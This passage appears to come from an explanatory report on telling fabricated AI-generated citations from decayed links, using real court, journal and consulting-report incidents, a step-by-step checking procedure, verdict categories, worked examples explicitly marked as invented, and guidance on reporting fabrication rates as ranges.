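In a New York foreclosure case, a borrower's appeal brief cited six court decisions that don't exist. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (Fisher, 2026), the defense called them citation or formatting errors and promised to correct them in its next brief. There it admitted a "serious error" but corrected nothing. The court counted at least 23 fabricated cases in five filings, more than half submitted after the defense knew about the problem. One was "Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v Regan",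 supposedly a New York decision. The citation led to an Illinois case with a different name, and no reported US case has the cited name. The lawyer admitted at the hearing that he had used AI, and the court fined him $5,000 for the fabricated cases.

In a third dispute, the author came closer to claiming that the sources were merely hard to find. Retraction Watch reported that Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, could not find 12 of the 14 references in a journal article on bowel surgery. Its author, Marie Atallah, said she had accidentally submitted the wrong draft. She had used AI tools while drafting and had kept some doubtful references "in case some of these were real but hard to find". She then sent a corrected list of 21 sources, of which Retraction Watch could verify only four. A third list of 25 appeared to be entirely real. That list shows that real literature on the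 subject exists, but not which sources she used when she wrote the article.

One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case with the invented *Varghese* decision, also thought his source was just obscure. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* quotes his testimony that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere". His firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases at the time, so a failed search there would have been weak evidence that the case didn't exist.

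Consulting firms have tended to correct or withdraw their reports. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* (2026) notes that Deloitte acknowledged errors in two reports and submitted amended versions, and that EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty programs in May 2026. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* says that KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents and opened an investigation after UBS, the UK's National Health Service and others said the report described their AI use incorrectly.

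beSpacific's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* summarizes an Ars Technica review of 23 cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers. The excuses it lists include hacking, a lost login and a rough draft, but not a vanished source. Court cases are a poor guide here, since lawyers mostly cite decisions that courts and publishers preserve. AI research reports mostly cite web pages, for which decay is a much more believable explanation. The misuse of decay as an excuse is therefore a risk that auditors should prepare for, but there is no evidence yet that it is common.

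### What a lost source should leave behind

An auditor can test a claim of decay, because a source that existed usually leaves traces besides its own page. Its website should have been running at the time. Other people may have cited it, and an archive may hold the page or the list that linked to it. Its author should remember it, and the person who cited it may have kept a file or a retrieval log.

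A real website is weak evidence that a reference is real, because models often attach invented works to real publications. One of the seven missing MAHA studies was supposedly in *JAMA Pediatrics*, a leading medical journal. In the EY Canada report, dead links pointed to Wired and to Cisco's security blog. The website counts against a reference only if it never existed or started after the supposed publication date.

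Citations by other people are more useful. When NOTUS searched Google for the exact title of a missing MAHA study on asthma drugs, the only result was the MAHA report. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a US appeals case in which a lawyer cited a decision called *Berg v. Knox Cnty.* The court searched the legal database Westlaw, and the only source it found citing such a decision was the lawyer's own briefing.

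But an invented source can acquire citations too. GPTZero's investigation, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, found that the EY Canada report cited a "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)" by McKinsey that doesn't exist. A blog post on a financial technology site had cited the same invented report six months earlier. An auditor who found the post might have concluded that McKinsey had published the report and later removed it. A citation is better evidence that the source existed if it predates chatbots, or if it describes something in the source that the title doesn't reveal.

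If an archive lacks the cited page, it may still have a page that would have listed it, such as an agency's list of publications or a blog's monthly index. If the cited item was real, a copy of that list saved soon after the supposed publication date should include it. This check is easy for journals, because their tables of contents survive website redesigns. The December 2022 issue of *JAMA Pediatrics* contains no study with the title cited in the MAHA report, so a dead link could not have explained why the study was missing. Decay can plausibly explain a missing journal article only if the whole journal has vanished, as some small open-access journals have.

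The named author is often the best person to ask whether a cited paper exists. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told NOTUS that she had researched the subject of the *JAMA Pediatrics* study but had not published a paper with that title or those co-authors. Harold Farber, the supposed first author of the asthma study, denied writing it or ever working with the other listed authors. Suppose one real author in 50 would fail to recognize their own paper, while nearly everyone would disown an invented one. A denial would then multiply the odds of fabrication by about 50, compared with two or three for a missing archived copy of an ordinary web page. An unsigned web page has no named author to ask, though the organization cited as its publisher may know whether it published the page.

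An author's denial can still mislead if the reference garbles a real work. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac did not recognize a reference to his own work in a dental journal. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in Nature, explain that the title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the wrong journal and a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint.

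A saved file counts only if it matches the reference and the citer can show that it predates the dispute. Atallah sent PDFs of real articles to Retraction Watch along with her second list, but most didn't match it. Having no saved file is much weaker evidence against the citer, because many honest writers don't keep copies.

The number of missing sources in one document matters too. Software can misread a single reference, but *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics papers, argues that such mistakes rarely come in a row, so a paper with several suspicious references very probably contains fabricated ones. This inference is less reliable than it sounds, because software can misread dozens of references in a PDF with an awkward layout, as happened in İlter's first audit.

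Decay is a poor explanation for the number of bad links in the EY Canada report. GPTZero found almost all of the report's web addresses broken or fake within months of publication, whereas only 38% of the pages in the Pew study were gone after more than ten years. The links also pointed to many unrelated sites, so no single redesign could have broken them all.

### Real sources taken for inventions

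The opposite mistake is accusing someone of inventing a source that exists. In a 2024 whistleblower case in Virginia, *Iovino v. Michael Stapleton Associates*, a federal judge wrote that a brief relied partly on "sources and quotations that appear not to exist". According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the judge ordered the lawyers to explain why the court should not sanction them or refer them to their state bars.

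Two of the supposedly non-existent cases turned out to be real. Above the Law's *Latest GPT ‘Fake Case’ Kerfuffle Brings New, More Exciting Ways* quotes a reply in which one of the lawyers, Thad Guyer, gave the correct location of each. The brief placed *United Therapeutics v. Watson Laboratories* in a Virginia court in 2017, but the decision came from Massachusetts in 2016. It dated *United States v. Mosby* to July 2021 instead of April 2022.

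Guyer answered the charge that the two cases were imaginary by showing where anyone could read them. His references to them were still badly wrong, which he blamed on the AI tools he had relied on. The judge was right to suspect two quotations attributed to other cases, because they did not appear in those cases. The references to the two real cases were chimeric, so an auditor who could only call them "real" or "fabricated" would have misdescribed them either way.

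The case of the dental paper that miscited Cabanac ended similarly. A co-author, Brett Duane, said the reference was a corrupted version of one that ChatGPT had suggested, and the journal corrected it to cite the real preprint. Chris Graf, head of research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, told Nature that some authors have documented exactly where an error arose, for example in a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable, and in those cases the publisher corrects the paper. He added that such references more often reflect wider problems with the content.

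Well-documented accusations over a page that had merely moved seem to be rarer, possibly because the accused can end the matter by sending a new link, and nobody then writes about it. Wrong suspicions are common at the screening stage, though. Nature and the company Grounded AI ran more than 4,000 publications from 2025 through the company's citation checker, and Nature's reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, they confirmed at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references led to genuine publications. The reporters couldn't decide about the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

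If Nature had relied on the software alone, it would therefore have made false accusations about at least 22 publications. Unusual reference styles caused some of the false flags. GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that its tool is more than 99% accurate and that a human expert had reviewed every citation it flagged in papers from the NeurIPS conference. The human review is more reassuring than the accuracy claim, since GPTZero flagged 47% of the genuine references in the CiteAudit test.

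Even the Lancet audit of fabricated references has references that could arouse suspicion. A reader commented on Retraction Watch that the journal's web page links each of the audit's ten references to a Google Scholar search, and that two of the searches found nothing. The reader didn't suggest that those two works were invented.

### What each mistake costs

A fabricated case that a judge fails to catch can affect the outcome of a lawsuit. In May 2026, a California appeals court reversed a judgment that had favored a man accused of abusing his son. Atkins (2026), in *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law*, reports that the trial judge had copied the man's bogus citations into her ruling despite a warning about them.

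A wrongly accused lawyer may face damaging publicity and a threat to their license. But a lawyer who cited a real case can usually produce it within hours, so courts can demand the case immediately and decide on punishment later. *Hallucination or Old-Fashioned Error?* (Berman, 2026) describes a federal court in Ohio doing something similar in March 2026. One side in a construction dispute argued that the other side's faulty citation was more than a typing error. The court let the other side file a correction but also ordered it to explain how the error had occurred.

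In a journal, an undetected fabricated reference wastes the time of everyone who looks for it. Waite became involved only because a psychologist at her hospital wanted to read two of the missing articles. An author who is falsely accused can lose the whole paper. The computational linguistics conference ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted. It later decided that they would have to go through the normal resubmission process, although it recognized that some authors might already have made travel plans. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, does not let authors resubmit a manuscript in which she has found a fabricated reference. In January 2026, she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions for this reason, after checking the suspicious references by hand.

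Because the penalties are so severe, editors should ask the author for the source before they decide. A query takes one email and a few days. Without one, the authors most harmed by mistakes will be those who cite local reports or journals in other languages. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of automated screening at about four cents per paper for one conference, so most of the expense is in the human checks that follow.

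Mistakes have different consequences in a benchmark that compares AI models. Nobody loses a job over one mislabeled link, and random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of links, but systematic mistakes don't. Counting every unfindable page as fabricated penalizes models that cite Chinese government sites or newspapers that block web archives. Excusing every dead link on a real website as decay lets models invent plausible addresses without penalty, and a developer who trains a model to score well on such a benchmark could make the problem worse. A court or an editor can ask the accused for the source, but benchmark designers usually can't, so they have less reason to favor one mistake over the other.

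### How unclear links change the headline rate

A published fabrication rate can change considerably depending on how the publisher treats unclear references. In its investigation of the EY Canada report, for example, GPTZero labelled one dead link "Hallucinated", even though its explanation that the article "has been removed or never existed at this path" allows for decay.

The KPMG report shows how large the effect can be. In a second investigation, GPTZero sorted the report's 45 citations into five that exist, 16 hallucinations, 12 labelled "unsure" and 12 it could not classify. The citations labelled hallucinations or "unsure" all seemed to be altered versions of real sources, with a wrong title, author or date. The unclassified ones were too vague to match confidently to any source.

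| What counts as fabricated | Citations (of 45) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only works shown never to have existed | 0 | 0% |
| Citations that GPTZero labelled hallucinations | 16 | 36% |
| Those and the "unsure" citations | 28 | 62% |
| Everything except the five that exist | 40 | 89% |

City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported that 40 of the 45 citation titles were fake. GPTZero says this too, but the claim is about the wording of the titles. GPTZero had not shown that any of the 45 citations was a pure invention, though readers could easily take the claim to mean that KPMG had cited 40 invented sources.

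A vendor could also lower its reported fabrication rate by choosing how to classify unclear cases. Suppose an AI system cites 1,000 pages and 100 of the links are dead. Checks confirm that 20 were fabricated and 30 have decayed, but the other 50 remain unclear. If the vendor counts all 50 as decayed, it can report a fabrication rate of 2%. A competitor that counts them as fabricated can report 7% for the same answers. A vendor that switched from the stricter rule last year to the looser one this year could announce a fall of more than 70% without improving the model.

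Dividing the unclear links in the same proportion as the clear ones would add 20 to the fabricated total and give a rate of 4%. Like İlter's adjustment, this would count links as fabricated without evidence against any of them.

With a separate unresolved category, the auditor reports 2% fabricated, 3% decayed and 5% unresolved. Readers can see that the fabrication rate is between 2% and 7%, as long as the confirmed labels are right. A vendor can no longer hide how it counts unresolved links, because it needs evidence about each link to move it out of that category.

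Naddaf and Quill reported their 13 undecided publications separately and left them out of their headline estimate. They projected from the 65 confirmed publications that more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million published in 2025 contain invalid references. If all 13 undecided publications also contained invalid references, the same calculation would give about 136,000.

A vendor could also abuse the category by stopping its checks early and leaving most of its dead links unresolved, which would keep the confirmed rate low. Auditors can limit this by fixing the list of checks before they see the results and publishing the unresolved links so that others can look for them. They can also investigate a random sample of those links more thoroughly. If a librarian checked 10 of the 50 unclear links in the example and found that four were fabricated, the best estimate for the whole system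 would be 4%, though a sample of 10 would leave a wide margin of error.

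## A checking procedure with worked cases

No single check separates fabricated references from decayed ones, so an auditor has to combine several. It makes sense to start with evidence that can disappear, such as a retrieval log, and to finish with checks that take up other people's time. The auditor should write down the planned checks before seeing any results, which makes it harder to stop checking an inconvenient reference early.

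1. Save the answer, the date and time, the model's name and settings, and any retrieval log the system supplies.
2. Extract the references from the source text if it is available, such as the author's bibliography file or the code of a web page. Use a PDF only when there is nothing else, and keep the original wording of each reference next to the extracted version.
3. Request every link on the same day and again at least a week later. If a link returns a refusal, a time-out or a connection error, open it in an ordinary browser, preferably from a second country as well.
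4. Remove tracking tags, stray punctuation and line breaks from any address that still fails, and try again.
5. Search several web archives for the cleaned address and read any copy that turns up. If there is none, look for an archived copy of the page that would have linked to the source.
6. Search for the work apart from its address, first by exact title and then by author and subject.
7. Look up any DOI or other identifier in the register that issued it, and check the table of contents of the journal issue or conference volume.
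8. Compare the title, authors, venue, year and pages with the record.
9. Ask whoever cited the source to produce it. If that fails, ask the named author or publisher whether it exists.
10. Give the remaining references to a second person, who judges them without seeing the first person's verdicts.

An auditor can stop once there is enough evidence for a verdict. But even a reference with a working link or DOI has to go through step 8, because the link may lead to a different work.

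### Reading and matching the references

The second step prevents both missed fabrications and false positives. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), in its revised audit of AI surveys, took the references from the LaTeX files used to produce the papers' PDFs. The first version had used the PDFs themselves and extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, so it missed nine of the 13 fabricated references. Bad extraction also produced hundreds of false positives.

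*Source or It Didn't Happen* compared the two formats by giving checkers the same references as bibliography files and as PDFs. The tool Hallucinator wrongly flagged 31 of 1,023 real references (3%) from the files and 99 of 579 (17%) from the PDFs. The PDF total is smaller, evidently because the tool failed to extract many of the references. CiteTracer, the paper's own system, wrongly labelled real references as hallucinated 3.3% of the time with the files and 6.8% with the PDFs.

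When only a PDF exists, a language model can help sort the text into fields. In the same paper, this raised the accuracy of extracted author lists from 85.6% to 98.2%. Also showing the model an image of each entry raised identifier accuracy from 93.1% to 96.5%. About one identifier in 29 was still wrong, so an auditor should compare a failed DOI with the printed page before blaming the author.

Steps 6 and 7 are separate because a work can exist even if its identifier is wrong. *MagTrace* (2026), which checks citations in AI answers about magnetism research, looks up the DOI and title separately and counts a paper as existing if either search finds it. It searches Crossref first, then OpenAlex, because Crossref covers older work poorly. It saves every lookup, so anyone can apply different rules later without repeating the searches.

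A loose title search can find the wrong paper. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes an automated check that marked several citations of a real work on number theory as verified after matching them to an unrelated preprint. In one case it matched a paper on gravitational waves because part of an author's surname was the same. The cited work did exist, but these matches were no evidence of that. *RefVerifier* (2026) reduces this risk by comparing the title on the first page of each downloaded paper with the title in the reference.

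### Six verdicts and the evidence they need

| Verdict | Meaning | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The source exists as cited | A live page or a register entry with the same title and authors |
| Decayed | The source existed at the cited address but is no longer there, or no longer says the same thing | Repeated failure of the link or a changed text, plus a readable archived copy, a log containing the page's text, or confirmation from the publisher |
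| Wrong details for a real work | The reference identifies a real work but contains an ordinary error | A record of the work, and differences that a typing error, an omission or a wrong identifier can explain |
| Chimeric | The reference joins parts of a real work to invented details | A record of the real work, and a detail that contradicts it, such as authors who never wrote it |
| Fabricated | The work or address never existed | Failed searches in places that should list it, plus positive evidence, such as a false detail or a complete list that lacks it |
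| Unresolved | The checks settle nothing | A list of the checks and their results |

"Confirmed" means only that the source exists. The auditor can tell whether it supports the claim only by reading it.

A failed search can become positive evidence of fabrication when the reference names a publication whose full contents are listed. Denny and colleagues could find no trace of a paper called "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education". The failed search alone would have left the reference unresolved, but the reference placed the paper in the 2025 proceedings of a particular conference, and those proceedings don't contain it. A reference to an unsigned web page seldom includes such details, so the auditor may need to ask the site's owner whether the page ever existed.

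The line between wrong details and a chimeric reference is less clear. It often depends on whether authors' names are missing or invented. But Denny and colleagues note that authors sometimes legally change their names, so an unfamiliar name isn't always invented. Many audits count chimeric references as fabricated. An auditor should report chimeric references and pure inventions separately, then give the total so readers can compare that figure with other audits.

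### Six invented cases

These cases and their numbers are invented for illustration. As with archives, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of fabrication by how much more likely that evidence is for a fabricated reference than for a real one.

Case 1 is a link that appears in the retrieval log but is dead the same day it is cited. An assistant cites a transport agency's page of freight statistics. An hour later the link returns a 404, even in a browser, and no archive has a copy. Pages rarely disappear within an hour, so suppose the auditor starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the model invented the address. If archives miss half of real pages like this one, the missing copy raises the odds to 20 to 1.

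The auditor then opens the log and sees that the system fetched several paragraphs of text from the page. Suppose logs show this for half of the real pages the assistant cites, but for only one in 1,000 invented addresses, because a few sites return an ordinary-looking page instead of an error. The log entry is 500 times more likely if the page was real, so the odds of fabrication fall to 1 to 25, a probability of about 4%. If the saved text contains the freight figure that the assistant quoted, the remaining doubt disappears. The auditor marks the citation "decayed" if the link still fails a week later and "confirmed" if the page comes back.

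In the second case, an AI-written memo cites a page on a state court's website. The address also appears in a footnote of a 2012 law review article, but the link is now dead. The Wayback Machine's 2019 capture only redirects to the court's home page, but its 2011 capture shows the budget table that the memo quotes. An invented address would almost never have such a copy, so the auditor doesn't need to calculate odds. The auditor marks the reference as decayed, and an editor can link to the 2011 copy.

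If the 2019 capture were the only one, the footnote would still show that somebody had cited the address long before chatbots. The address could contain a typo, though, so the auditor would look for an archived page of the court's site that linked to the table.

In the third case, a reference gives the title, authors, journal, volume and pages of an article on soil bacteria, but the DOI resolver has no record of its DOI. The auditor checks the original file, in case the extraction software cut the DOI short, and finds the same string there. A title search finds the article with the same authors and pages, but its DOI ends in different digits. The auditor classifies the reference as "wrong details for a real work". The model may well have made up the DOI, but a person could also have miscopied it, and readers can still find the article.

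In case 4, the arXiv number leads to a paper with the cited title, but only one of the five authors named in the reference is on the paper. The auditor checks every arXiv version, since authors can join or leave between versions, and looks for authors who have changed their names. Neither check explains the other four names, so the auditor classifies the reference as "chimeric".

Automated checkers can easily miss such cases. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes a reference to ATOM3D, a real paper about machine learning on molecules, in which seven of the ten cited authors are not among the paper's 13. Three checkers accepted the reference, and two wrongly reported that the authors matched. CiteAnchor's own system labelled the reference fake but also identified the real paper, which is more useful to an editor than the label alone. In another example, the arXiv number belongs to a different paper,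 so an auditor would have to search for the cited title before choosing a verdict.

In case 5, a link to a journal article returns a 403, and in a browser the site requires visitors to prove they are human. The site would probably respond the same way to an invented article's address, so the 403 doesn't show whether the article exists. But Crossref has a record of the DOI with the cited title, authors and year, so the auditor marks the reference "confirmed" without having read the article. If there were no DOI, the auditor could look for the article in the journal's table of contents. If the publisher blocked that too and no database listed the article, the reference would stay unresolved.

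In case 6, an assistant cites a 2019 drainage report, a PDF on a town council's website. The site is real, but the link returns a 404 and no archive has the file or a page that would have listed it. Suppose earlier audits of this assistant found three decayed links for every fabricated one, so the odds of fabrication start at 1 to 3. If archives miss 60% of real files like this one, the missing copy multiplies those odds by 1/0.6, which brings the probability of fabrication to 36%.

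The regional library's catalogue doesn't list the report either. A report that archives missed is probably obscure enough for the library to have missed it too, so this second failure is probably weaker evidence of fabrication than it would be alone. The catalogue lacks half of all council reports, so if the two failures were independent, the second would double the odds of fabrication again and raise the probability to 53%. If the catalogue lacks 80% of the reports that archives also lack, the second failure multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the probability is 41%. The reference is unresolved in either case.

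The auditor then writes to the council. If the clerk sends the file, the reference has decayed. If the clerk finds nothing, and such a search would miss one real report in five, the probability of fabrication rises to between 78% and 85%. That still isn't enough for an accusation, because about one in five would be wrong. A false detail could settle the question. For example, if every search has failed and the reference credits the 2019 report to a council department that was only set up in 2022, the auditor can call it fabricated.

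### Differences from published procedures

Most published checkers handle only scholarly references and skip the steps for links and archives. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, presents a free web tool of this kind. It asks Crossref for up to three candidates and scores the best one out of 100. If the score is below 70 or some detail looks wrong, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. When the title matches well but the authors don't, it calculates:

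confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

The author score is the percentage of the paper's real authors who appear in the reference. A chimeric reference with a perfect title but only one of the paper's four real authors would get a matching score of 100 − 0.5 × 75 = 62.5. CheckIfExist would report that this reference exists, because its score is above the threshold of 50. The tool also warns about suspicious authors and lowers its confidence, but in the published pseudocode these penalties don't change that result. The procedure above would classify the reference as chimeric because of its invented authors.

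The pseudocode also seems to cause false alarms. It confirms an author only if all three databases list that person for the paper, and it reports everyone else as potentially fabricated. If one database lacks the paper, the tool would therefore warn about every real author. This might help explain the tool's many false flags in the test by Badalova and Mayr, although Abbonato's written description is less strict and the released program may differ from the pseudocode.

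Abbonato gives no error rates for the tool. The tool can export a corrected version of each reference, based on the database record. This helps with a misspelled title, but for a fabricated reference it could substitute a real paper that the citing author has never read. An auditor should keep the original reference and leave any replacement to the citing author.

RefChecker, the tool behind the audit by Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, searches more thoroughly. Its language model must look for a page dedicated to the cited work, and a mention in another paper's reference list doesn't count (Russinovich, *RefChecker*). Auditors should adopt this rule, since other papers can cite a phantom reference too. But RefChecker can label a reference as likely fabricated merely because it found no exact source. Its documentation gives the example of "Llama guard" by "M. A. Research", which the tool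 flags because academic databases have no matching paper. Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and the author's name looks like "Meta AI Research" abbreviated by software that mistook it for a person's name. The procedure above would classify this reference as a real work with wrong details.

*HalluCitation Matters* also accepts a failed search as enough to call a reference hallucinated. Its reviewers used that label if they could find no corresponding paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details matched no reliable source. Shi and colleagues likewise label a reference fake when they find no record. Their system also stores the references it has verified and accepts a new one without searching if it is similar enough to a stored one. A chimeric reference that differs from a verified one by a single author might pass this way. It is safer to store search results,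 as *MagTrace* does, and judge every reference afresh.

Denny and colleagues come closest to this procedure, because they required both failed searches and false details. They also had a second reviewer search again for every candidate without a credible record. But they studied published papers, so they didn't need retrieval logs or repeated link checks. The urlhealth tool checks links but doesn't search for the work at another address.

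Published procedures also differ in how they get a second opinion. *CiteCheck* (2026) uses a second language model to review cases in which an identifier leads to a real paper but its title differs from the one cited. The second model is given the first one's label, score and reasoning, which could lead it to repeat the same mistake. A person who sees only the reference and the saved search results can disagree more freely. When a finding could lead to a penalty, the auditor should also allow an appeal, as ICLR did.

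### How to report the results

An audit should report the fabrication rate as a range, counting every unresolved reference as real for the low end and as fabricated for the high end. İlter's revision covered 9,281 references but could check only 9,012. The 13 fabrications are 0.14% of the total, but if the 269 unchecked references were also fabricated, the rate would be 3.0%. The true rate is probably near the low end, because legitimate references to websites and code are often hard to check. *MagTrace* left out 41 of its 589 citations because the closest title was too similar to reject and too different to accept. Counting those both ways would make the range seven percentage points wide.

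Rao and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5.1's Reddit links. They reported the rate of dead links with the Reddit links counted as working, with them counted as dead, and with them left out (10.4%). Publishing all three figures lets readers see how much the rate depends on how the Reddit links are counted.

The range doesn't allow for wrong verdicts. To estimate those, the auditor should run the same procedure on some references known to be real and some known to be invented, without telling the reviewers which are which. Both groups should resemble the references in the audit, because a checker that does well on famous papers may do badly on council reports. *Source or It Didn't Happen* tested its system on 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers. The system flagged 929 and marked the other 28 as "potential". That set contains no real references, so the false-flag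 rate has to come from a different test.

With both error rates, an auditor can correct the result:

fabricated share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose a checker flags 60 of 1,000 references. In the tests, it wrongly flagged 6 of 200 real references (3%) and caught 90 of 100 invented ones (90%). The corrected share of invented references is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 3.4%. But the false-flag rate is based on only 6 errors, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. At 1.4% the corrected share would be 5.2%, and at 6.4% false flags could account for all 60. If fabrication is rare, the auditor needs a much larger test. Even a checker that flags none of 300 real references could have a false-flag rate of 1%.

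The auditor should also report the number of references and documents, and how they were chosen. Fabrications tend to cluster in a few documents, as in İlter's sample, where 11 of the 13 were in two papers. İlter's confidence interval matches a standard formula that treats every reference as independent, so it is probably too narrow. *HalluCitation Matters* stopped checking a paper as soon as it found one hallucinated reference. This saves time and shows how many papers are affected, but not how many references are hallucinated.

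For each link, the auditor should record the dates of both checks and the country they were made from, because a page that loads in Shanghai today may fail in Amsterdam or disappear next month. For archived copies, the auditor should also record the capture date. The report should state how often the two reviewers agreed before they discussed their verdicts. The mathematics audit had one reader, and Denny and colleagues divided 828 records between two people when they classified errors, so neither could measure agreement at that stage. Having both reviewers judge the same 100 references would be enough for a rough estimate.
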